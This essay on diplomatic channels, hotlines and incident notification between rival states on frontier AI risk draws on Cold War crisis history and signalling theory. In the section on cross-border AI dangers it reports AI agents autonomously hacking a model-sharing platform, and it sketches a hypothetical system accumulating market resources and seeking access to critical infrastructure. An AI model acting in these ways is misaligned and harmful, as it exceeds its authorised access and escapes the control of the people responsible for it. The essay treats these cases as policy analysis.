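# Diplomatic channels between rival states on frontier AI risk

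## What a diplomatic channel does and why frontier AI may need one

A diplomatic channel is an established way for one government to send messages to another. Examples include embassies, regular meetings between officials, telephone lines between defense ministries and, less formally, professors and retired generals who carry ideas between governments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The agreement grew out of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies and methods that produce them.

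Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, usually from universities, business and civil society. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Academics can suggest ideas that officials could not raise without seeming to concede them, but academics cannot commit their governments to anything. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* therefore treats Track 2 as valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments.

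A hotline is a direct link that two governments or militaries keep ready for urgent messages. The best known has connected Moscow and Washington since 1963. Others operate at lower levels, between navies or foreign ministries. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) distinguishes leaders' hotlines, which are for managing crises, from lower-level ones, which are meant to keep a mishap from becoming a crisis.

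A hotline is also a confidence-building measure, a modest step that makes one side's actions easier for the other to understand without limiting its weapons. Another is incident notification, in which one government voluntarily tells the other that a serious AI incident has happened or may be under way. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system malfunctions, is open to misuse or compromise, or behaves unexpectedly, and causes or threatens harm. The two sides need a notification threshold, an agreed test of when an incident is serious enough to report. Neither measure provides verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, so a government that receives a notification has to rely on the sender's word.

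### Four jobs for a channel

The most urgent job of a diplomatic channel is to clarify an event. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want the Chinese military to know quickly that nobody intended what the system is doing.

A government can also use a channel to signal what it will or won't do, and on what conditions. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Harvard Kennedy School calls the intellectual father of the hotline, gives an example in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). In 1912 the British cabinet sent a minister to Berlin with a message about battleships. If Germany kept to its original building plan, Britain would keep to its own; if not, Britain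 would build two extra ships for every extra German one. Winston Churchill, whose idea it was, wanted the Germans to know Britain's reaction before they spent the money; he did not have a disarmament treaty in mind.

Exchanging technical knowledge is slower. Engineers might compare how they test a model before release, or which safeguards have failed. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

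Finally, talks can prepare agreements that nobody is ready to sign yet. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested frameworks and looked for common ground on loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

These jobs need different people. A duty officer can report a malfunction at any hour but cannot negotiate a treaty, and an engineer who can explain why a model misbehaved has no authority to promise that no attack will follow.

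### Why rivals misread each other

Two governments can each want only to keep what they have and still frighten each other. This happens because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies, whatever the British intended.

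Jervis thought two failures of empathy made this dilemma worse. A government does not see that its own arms look threatening, so it takes a rival's arming in response as proof of aggression. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, no Soviet objection could count as evidence of fear. But Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s. Partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, they believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, so a diplomatic channel used only for reassurance would have served them badly.

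The competition over AI could become a security dilemma. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in an essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. The essay called for a slowdown on safety grounds. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

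In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why German leaders in 1914 could not have avoided misreading their rivals by asking London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. His answer is that governments have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it. In his model, state A decides how much of a disputed good to seize, and state B then either fights or gives way. Suppose B can first announce, without any penalty, what it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough regardless of its real intentions. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand as before, so the risk of war does not change. Economists call such statements cheap talk. To be believed, B has to do something it would be less willing to do if it were bluffing, such as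 mobilizing troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that its leaders would be punished for breaking.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that words alone can carry information when two sides' interests overlap, so a hotline can do more than the argument above would imply at full strength. Suppose an airline is hiring a pilot and a steward, and the pilot's job pays more. The airline cannot check an applicant's flying hours, but it can partly believe the claim, because an applicant who lies may end up crashing a plane. The more the two sides' interests overlap, the more precise their messages can be. In a purely zero-sum relationship, words alone carry no information.

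In Trager's historical case, Germany told Russia in 1876, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality in a Russian war against Austria-Hungary. The message had no public audience and required no direct sacrifice, but Russia believed it because Germany risked a breach with Russia by sending it. A government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would probably not have taken that risk. Trager also cites Anne Sartori's work on reputation, in which governments have some reason not to bluff because they need others to believe them later.

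Accidents fall between Fearon's case and the pilot's. The innocent side badly wants the other to learn the truth, and the other badly wants to know it, but an attacker would also want to appear innocent. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguishes an inspection system's ability to catch a government that is hiding something from its ability to help an innocent government prove its innocence. During a false alarm, the second ability is what matters. Schelling doubted that telling the truth would be enough in most such cases. The suspected side would have to prove facts about its forces and show that it could not exploit the other side's restraint if the other side believed it.

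### AI dangers that cross borders

In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Lim and Kok recount. Both companies are based in the United States, so the attack did not set one great power against another. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide, probably within hours, whether it was an accident or an American operation.

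Stolen models are a different kind of problem. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets its abilities and can remove its safeguards. Distillation is a milder form of copying, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's output. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. A hotline seems unlikely to settle that dispute. Fearon's argument applies most strongly here because one side's loss is largely the other's gain.

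Rival states' interests are much closer on biological misuse. If a model helped someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak could cross borders wherever the model was developed, so each government would want an early warning, even from a rival. Their interests are also close on loss of control, at least once it has happened. In another of Ruhl's invented scenarios, China learns that a leading lab in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have minutes to act together. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* describes a further danger from military uses, in which a government could respond to one AI failure with more AI-enabled weapons, each of which can also fail and prompt the same response.

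The nuclear precedent only partly fits frontier AI. Governments owned the missiles that the Cold War hotline was about, but frontier AI is built by private companies, which may know about an accident well before their governments do. Lim and Kok single out private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the American proposal for an alert system.

The technology also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Ruhl warns that measures built around current capabilities may stay relevant for only a few months. Yet the two governments held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

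Attacks by software agents are also harder to attribute than ballistic missile launches, which come from an identifiable location. The agents can work through rented or hijacked computers in several countries. Even correctly tracing an attack to one company's model does not establish whether a government ordered the attack, a criminal stole the model, or the developer lost control of it.

### A worked example: calls and silence

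The numbers in this example are invented. AI agents shut down part of State A's power grid, and the trail leads to a company in State B. A's analysts think it 30% likely that B attacked deliberately and 70% likely that the event was an accident. They also believe that B calls after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. (An attacker may call to pose as innocent, or keep quiet so that its victim does not prepare. Trager's model contains states that stay silent for just this reason.)

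Picture 100 such events. Thirty are attacks, and B calls after 12 of them. Seventy are accidents, and B calls after 56. That makes 68 calls, of which 12 come from an attacker:

P(attack | call) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%

B says nothing in the other 32 events, and 18 of those (about 56%) are attacks. So a call lowers A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 18%, and silence raises it to 56%.

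The result depends on how differently B behaves when innocent and when guilty. The table keeps the starting estimate at 30% and varies that difference.

| Invented case | B calls after accidents | B calls after attacks | A's estimate after a call | A's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Attackers call as often as the innocent | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
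| B almost never uses the line | 2% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| B's government hears of only half its companies' accidents in time | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B calls with evidence that an attacker can rarely supply | 80% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

If attackers call as often as innocent states do, A learns nothing from a call or from silence, which is the situation Fearon describes. If B rarely uses the line, A already expects silence, so silence changes A's estimate by only a fraction of a percentage point.

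In the fourth case, B's government is as honest as in the starting case, but it cannot report accidents that its country's private developers have not reported to it, and that alone makes its calls worthless as evidence. An AI channel between capitals therefore seems to depend heavily on a reporting channel inside each country. The last case puts numbers on Schelling's point about authentication. For AI, the evidence might be server logs or a visible shutdown of the agents at an agreed moment, though a company may be reluctant to show a rival state how its systems work.

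The starting case also shows that a line people expect to work can make a missed call dangerous. Fourteen of the 32 silences follow accidents. If A retaliates whenever its estimate passes 50%, it will strike an innocent B in 14 events out of 100. Without a line, A's estimate would have stayed at 30% and it would have held back.

### The case for opening lines before a crisis

Schelling gave a practical reason for setting up a channel in advance: without one, leaders may have no fast way to reach each other. He also argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that in a false alarm the two sides may have only hours to find a way to stand down together, and no time to set up means of observation or work out what to propose. He therefore favored standby arrangements with more capacity than ordinary business requires. Ruhl applies this reasoning to AI and argues against waiting for an AI equivalent of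 the Cuban missile crisis.

Rivals can do all of this without liking each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system would rest on shared vulnerabilities and would not need strategic trust first. Schelling made a similar point with a story from Xenophon, which Isegoria reprints. A Greek commander retreating from Persia asked to meet his Persian counterpart to end their mutual suspicion, and the Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling thought the Greeks' mistake was believing that only trust could remove the danger of distrust.

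The worked example supports opening a channel early, but installing a line is not enough. A's analysts need to know roughly how often B calls when it is innocent and when it is not, and they can only learn that from experience. In the case where B almost never calls, the 18% assumes more than A could know, because so few past calls would give A no good grounds for believing that accidents prompt them twice as often as attacks do. Small, frequent notices about minor incidents would supply such grounds. Jervis recommended something similar for cooperation in general, which was to break one large transaction into many small ones so that each side can watch how the other behaves while little is at stake. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) focuses on the habit itself.

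China has at times left crisis lines unanswered, and Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, wonders whether the two sides would use an AI alert system effectively. Miller adds that governments can use a hotline for threats and lies as easily as for reassurance, and that its speed can do harm when a dispute needs time or some ambiguity. He still thinks hotlines are worth having as insurance.

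Deception looks like the most serious of these worries, and in the example it does harm when A underestimates how often B calls after an attack. If B calls after 80% of its attacks and A knows it, A ignores the calls and is no worse off than without a line. If A still believes the figure is 40%, it will lower its estimate to 18% when it should have stayed at 30%, and may stand down during an attack.

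## American–Soviet crisis channels, 1962 to 1991

American and Soviet leaders had no direct line to each other when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. On October 26, with American warships patrolling the approaches to Cuba, Khrushchev offered to ship no more arms to the island if President Kennedy promised not to invade it (Khrushchev, 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*). A messenger delivered his letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy cabled a translation, which the White House received at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the delivery.

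By then it was 4:15 on Saturday morning in Moscow. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy explains that Khrushchev had expected an American invasion and decided to ask for more when he woke to find that none had come. His second, tougher message went out before the White House had finished answering the first. A faster line would have given Kennedy most of Friday to accept the original offer, but it would not have stopped Khrushchev from changing his mind.

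Soviet diplomats in Washington also risked delays because they gave their telegrams to a Western Union messenger. Ruhl quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin as saying he could only pray that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

Both leaders ended up communicating through the news media. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) shows that Kennedy released his answer to the press as he sent it on Saturday evening. The next day Gromyko (1962), in *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*, told Dobrynin that Khrushchev's favorable reply would go out by radio. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered that broadcast before the official text had reached him. Radio was fast but public, so Kennedy's private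 assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey had to go through his brother Robert, who met Dobrynin in person.

### The hotline

Eight months later, on June 20, 1963, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline. According to Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), Schelling had proposed a line in 1958, and American military officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to Moscow without their knowledge. The Soviet Union had asked for better communications between heads of government in July 1962, but only as part of a package for general disarmament. In December the United States suggested taking such measures one at a time, so a line could go ahead while the other measures stayed in dispute.

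The memorandum required each government only to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither side promised to send messages, answer them or tell the truth in them. American negotiators had wanted to reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but saw no need to list in advance every situation when a leader might use it.

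The hotline, which was never a telephone, began as two teleprinter circuits: a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. The backup was useful because a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plow each cut the cable. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Electrospaces gives two reasons for choosing text: a leader on the telephone has to respond at once and may misspeak or mishear, and in the 1960s engineers could hardly encrypt speech well enough for a conversation at this level.

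The memorandum also divided the work and the costs evenly. Each country gave the other four teleprinters with a year's spare parts. The Soviet Union paid to lease the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for Washington to London, and they split the cost of the stretch in between. They bought a Norwegian encryption machine on the open market, so neither had to reveal its own methods. The machine combined each message with an equally long tape of random data, and only someone with an identical tape could recover the text. Each government made the tapes for its outgoing messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which handed them to the host's operators.

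Six two-person teams worked eight-hour shifts at the American end of the hotline, in the Pentagon's command center. A commissioned officer who served as presidential translator led each shift. When a real message arrived, the team locked the doors and reported directly to the president. The Soviet operators were civilians working from Communist Party headquarters. Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, usually a poem, short story or other nonpolitical text.

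Later agreements made the line faster and harder to cut. A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which entered service in 1978. Under the State Department's *Agreement ... To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), the two sides added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. The old teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of about 3,000 words would have taken some 45 minutes to print, a small fraction of the time it took in 1962. The line has carried email since 2008.

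### What leaders did with the hotline

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive hotline message on the morning of June 5, 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages before the fighting ended on June 10, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The line had been tested hourly for nearly four years, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered only on June 5 that it ended at the Pentagon, not the White House, and ordered a connection between the two.

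Operators stamped times on the messages, and the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* reproduces many of them. The table compares five of Kosygin's messages with Khrushchev's 1962 letter. All times are in Washington time.

| Soviet message | Left Soviet hands | Reached the president or the White House | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, 1962 | 9:43 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |
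| June 6, 1967 | 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 min |
| June 7, 1967 | 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 min |
| June 10, 1967 | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 min |
| June 10, 1967 | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 min |
| June 10, 1967 | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 min |

Messages on the Washington–Moscow hotline took about 15 minutes on average in 1967, including a first translation. Leaders usually took longer than that to respond. On June 6, Johnson proposed that the Soviet Union support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took about eight hours to reply. In the meantime, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was a worse deal for Moscow's Arab allies. Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran ambassador to Moscow who sat with Johnson during the exchanges, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that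 Washington would probably have accepted a withdrawal too. Messages between Moscow and Fedorenko traveled more slowly than those on the hotline, and Thompson attributed the outcome to a Soviet communications problem.

Thompson thought the best use of the line came on June 8. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft at about 11 a.m., and Thompson recalled that this made a big impression on the Russians. But the Sixth Fleet's commander had already sent an order at 10:40 to recall all strikes, so for at least part of the flight the Soviets had no American explanation for it.

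The Soviets could also check some of what Johnson wrote. Egypt had claimed that American carrier aircraft were taking part in the Israeli attack. In his message of June 6, Johnson denied this and pointed out that Moscow knew where the carriers were. According to a note in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), Soviet ships had been following the carriers since June 2 and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Johnson's message was a call with evidence that a guilty sender could not easily have supplied.

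On June 10 Kosygin threatened over the hotline that if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary" steps, which could include military ones. Thompson checked the Russian text to be sure that it included "military". Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer might look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm reply, but he also turned the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, intending Moscow to learn of the move by means other than the hotline. CIA director Richard Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines watching the fleet would report the change of course at once, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

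Kosygin's next message left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's calm reply left Washington, so the messages probably crossed. The tension eased once televised proceedings at the UN showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Washington had been pressing the Israeli ambassador to agree to one. The hotline kept the leaders in contact that morning, but the fighting stopped for other reasons.

The public record is thinner for later crises. The official account published with the 1963 memorandum confirms that leaders used the hotline again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. But Dobrynin read the gravest message of that war to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. In that message, sent on October 24, Leonid Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide.

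In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and warn of lasting damage to relations. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was false. Soviet forces stayed for nine years. Neither government had misread the other's military movements, so there was little for a hotline to clear up. Electrospaces also lists hotline use during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the threat of a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1981 and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982, but the list does not show what the messages achieved.

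### Nuclear accidents and the duty to notify

The hotline let leaders send warnings but did not require them to. The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 30, 1971, added that requirement for a small class of events. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), two working groups attached to the strategic arms talks had done the preparatory work, one on nuclear incidents and the other on improving the hotline. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorized act could start a nuclear war even with elaborate precautions.

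PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, summarizes three obligations. Each side would maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as it thought necessary. Each would notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on its warning systems, created a risk of nuclear war. Each would also give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for anything that needed prompt clarification.

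The weak point was the notification threshold. A government had to report an event only if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government with the information made that judgment. On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed what looked like a full Soviet nuclear strike. Officers established within minutes that the alarm was false, and Washington did not use the hotline. Five days later, Brezhnev complained to Carter about the incident. By the American reading, there was nothing left to report because the danger had passed, but Soviet leaders evidently thought they had a stake in knowing how close the mistake had come to causing war.

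### The two navies

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed and crowded each other, and occasionally collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. At the Moscow summit in May 1972, US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the State Department published as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

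The agreement set rules that a ship's captain could follow. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and keep out of the way of the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance could follow its target but could not endanger or embarrass it. Crews could not practice attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge. Captains had to announce their maneuvers with agreed signals, by flag, light or sound, so that an officer who spoke no Russian could still tell that the ship ahead was about to launch aircraft. Each navy also had to warn mariners several days ahead of dangerous activities on the high seas. *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas, protocol to agreement* (1973) extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships.

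Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so the agreement has none. It also left out submerged submarines because both navies had too much to hide about them.

The navies handled incidents themselves. They exchanged reports through their naval attachés in Moscow and Washington, and delegations of naval officers met annually to review the past year's incidents. Officers who complained at one meeting could expect to face complaints at the next. They also shared a professional standard, because the agreement built on international collision-avoidance rules that both sides' captains already knew.

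The usual figures, from the US Navy, are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. They are the best available measure of the effect of a Cold War crisis channel, but they are weak evidence. Only one side did the counting, and whether an incident is "serious" is partly a matter of opinion. Soviet captains also gained experience on the open ocean over the same period, which may account for some of the drop. Better political relations cannot easily explain it, because relations were worse in the early 1980s than a decade earlier.

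In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. No signal or annual meeting would have prevented the collisions, because each captain understood what the other was doing. The two governments settled the matter in 1989 with a joint statement on the law of passage. The dispute was a legal one, so a joint statement was the right instrument for it rather than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covered the high seas.

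### Routine notices from 1987

By the 1980s the two governments had a hotline between their leaders and an arrangement between their navies, but no channel for routine nuclear matters. The *Agreement ... on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created one. Each side opened a center in its capital, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defense Ministry, and a satellite link connected them. Officers on duty around the clock sent standard notices by fax, while leaders kept the hotline for crises. Staff from the two centers also met regularly to discuss how the system was working.

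At the Moscow summit of 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other through the centers at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Earlier agreements had covered only some strategic launches, as Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains. The 1971 agreement, for example, required no notice of a test that stayed within Soviet territory. The 1988 agreement has no such exception, so knowing whether a launch was announced helps an American officer judge whether to worry about it. The centers also carried notices under the arms control treaties, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

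Such notifications later became routine. Under New START, the strategic arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or about 2,000 a year. By comparison, the two leaders exchanged 20 messages on the hotline in 1967, during its busiest episode with a public record. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

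### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 the hotline was working, the Accidents Measures Agreement was in force, and the two navies were meeting annually, but these channels did not prevent what may have been the most dangerous misunderstanding since the Cuban missile crisis. From November 2 to 11 NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO had changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. The exercise messages also moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at full alert. A British intelligence summary reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes both changes.

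The Soviet 4th Air Army responded with an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had been in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe. Perroots did not recommend raising the Western alert. As he retired in 1989, he asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun to ready their own forces as a precaution. CIA staff who reviewed his account conceded that another officer in his place might have recommended that, with serious consequences.

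Historians still dispute how frightened the Soviet leadership was. A presidential advisory board interviewed more than 75 people and concluded in 1990 that there was "little doubt" the Soviets were genuinely worried, and that some of their forces seemed to be preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike. Analysts who studied the "war scare" for the CIA did not know how much of it was real fear and how much parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used for their own ends. Reagan's view is also uncertain. His national security adviser recalled that Reagan suspected either paranoia or a bluff, and thought the United States should not let it affect policy. But in his diary for November 18, 1983, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

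Nobody used the hotline during the exercise, and neither side seems to have had much reason to. American leaders did not know there was a misunderstanding to clear up. The advisory board blamed them for assuming that, because they knew they would not start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too. This was the first of the two failures of empathy that Jervis described. Soviet officers who suspected a surprise attack had little to gain from asking the Americans, who would deny it whether or not it was true. A crisis line is useful only if at least one side knows that a misunderstanding exists and believes that the other will listen.

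Advance notice of the exercise might have helped more. A heavily redacted memorandum of March 1984 suggests that some American officials already favored warning Moscow of future nuclear exercises. In 1989 the two governments agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year. That rule would not have covered Able Archer, which consisted mostly of messages between headquarters.

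### Did these channels prevent a war?

The two countries set up crisis channels and did not go to war, but the record is much weaker evidence than it seems that the channels prevented one. Ruhl explains that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. Even published records can be withdrawn later. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's account, from its own published history without notice.

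Even a complete archive would leave the second problem, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how large it is. Suppose that each serious crisis carries a 5% risk of war without a working hotline, and that a hotline either does nothing or halves the risk to 2.5%. Electrospaces lists seven international conflicts from 1967 to 1982 in which leaders used the line. The chance of getting through all seven without a war is:

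If the hotline does nothing: 0.95⁷ ≈ 70%

If the hotline halves the risk: 0.975⁷ ≈ 84%

Peace is likely whether or not the hotline works. Someone who started out 50% confident that it works should raise that to about 55% after seeing no war, and would need more than 110 such crises without a war to reach 95%. The absence of war is therefore almost no evidence of whether hotlines work, even if they work very well.

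Better relations could also explain both the agreements and the calm. The hotline followed a crisis that had frightened both leaders, and the two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same summer they agreed to set it up. The agreements of 1971 and 1972 came out of détente, and those of 1987 and 1988 out of Gorbachev's reforms. Scientists on both sides also found it easier to talk to each other in those years. Governments that already want to avoid a war are more likely both to sign such agreements and to stay out of war anyway. Nuclear weapons gave both leaders a strong reason for caution, and the two countries had survived crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without a hotline.

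Particular events provide better evidence. Documents on the 1967 case describe a specific possible misunderstanding, a message that addressed it, and an experienced diplomat who thought the message worked. But he was on the sending side, and Soviet commanders might have worked out the reason for the flight on their own. The fall in naval incidents is stronger evidence, since there were enough incidents to count and they declined even as political relations worsened. Collisions at sea are far less serious than nuclear war, however. The agreement very likely prevented some accidents, but no one knows whether any of them would have led to war.

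### Features that seem to have mattered

The most plausible advantage of the later channels over the original hotline is that they carried regular traffic. Over hundreds of launches, each side could compare the other's launch notices with what its own satellites and radars then saw, and so learn how the other government behaved when it had something to hide or explain. The hotline, which both governments kept for emergencies, never built up such a record. Its hourly test messages, which were poems, showed only that the circuit worked. When Carter used it to send Brezhnev a personal message outside a crisis, the Soviets objected that this was an improper use of the line.

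It also seems to have helped that the two navies' sailors dealt directly with each other. They could discuss whether a destroyer had turned too late without discussing who was to blame for the Cold War. By contrast, when American hotline operators asked Moscow in 1967 how to address the Soviet premier, they were told "Comrade Kosygin", and Johnson's first message went out that way. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, was startled, and the Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened, but only because he knew the Americans well.

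Narrow scope made the agreements possible but limited what they could do. The navies' agreement did not cover submarines or set fixed distances between vessels, and the hotline's founders dropped the rest of the disarmament agenda. Each omission removed a reason to refuse, but together they meant that no agreement covered some dangerous events, including Able Archer and, arguably, the false alarm of 1979.

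The two sides also had similar things to lose. Both had large navies, long-range missiles and warning systems that could fail, so the same rule restricted each of them about equally. Cooperation did not require equal technology. By 1984 the Americans were supplying the fax machines and encryption equipment for both ends of the hotline, and the Soviet Union paid for its share.

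## Scientific contacts across the Cold War divide, 1955 to 1991

American and Soviet scientists were meeting privately to argue about nuclear weapons while governments were setting up hotlines. The meetings grew out of a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on July 9, 1955. Kraft and Sachse, in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe it as a call by eleven eminent scientists, including Albert Einstein, to end the arms race and nuclear tests. Two years later the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for a conference in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the series its name. Rani writes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that before then, scientists from the two countries had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

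Participants were supposed to speak for themselves, not for their countries, and they mostly avoided publicity. The full conferences were too large for detailed work. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, participants suggested a smaller American–Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975 (Kubbig 1996, *Communicators in the Cold War*).

### The argument against missile defense

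The best-known case of scientists' influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to think that these defenses would make both countries less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defense that can stop 200. If one side launches all its missiles in a surprise attack, 800 get through. If the other side has 250 left to retaliate with, only 50 get through. A defense too weak to stop a first strike can still stop most of the retaliation, which gives each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

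The same numbers lead to an arms race. To land 250 warheads in retaliation, a country that has been attacked would need 450 surviving missiles. If only a quarter survive, it must have 1,800 before the attack. Its rival can make the same calculation, so both have a reason to build more missiles.

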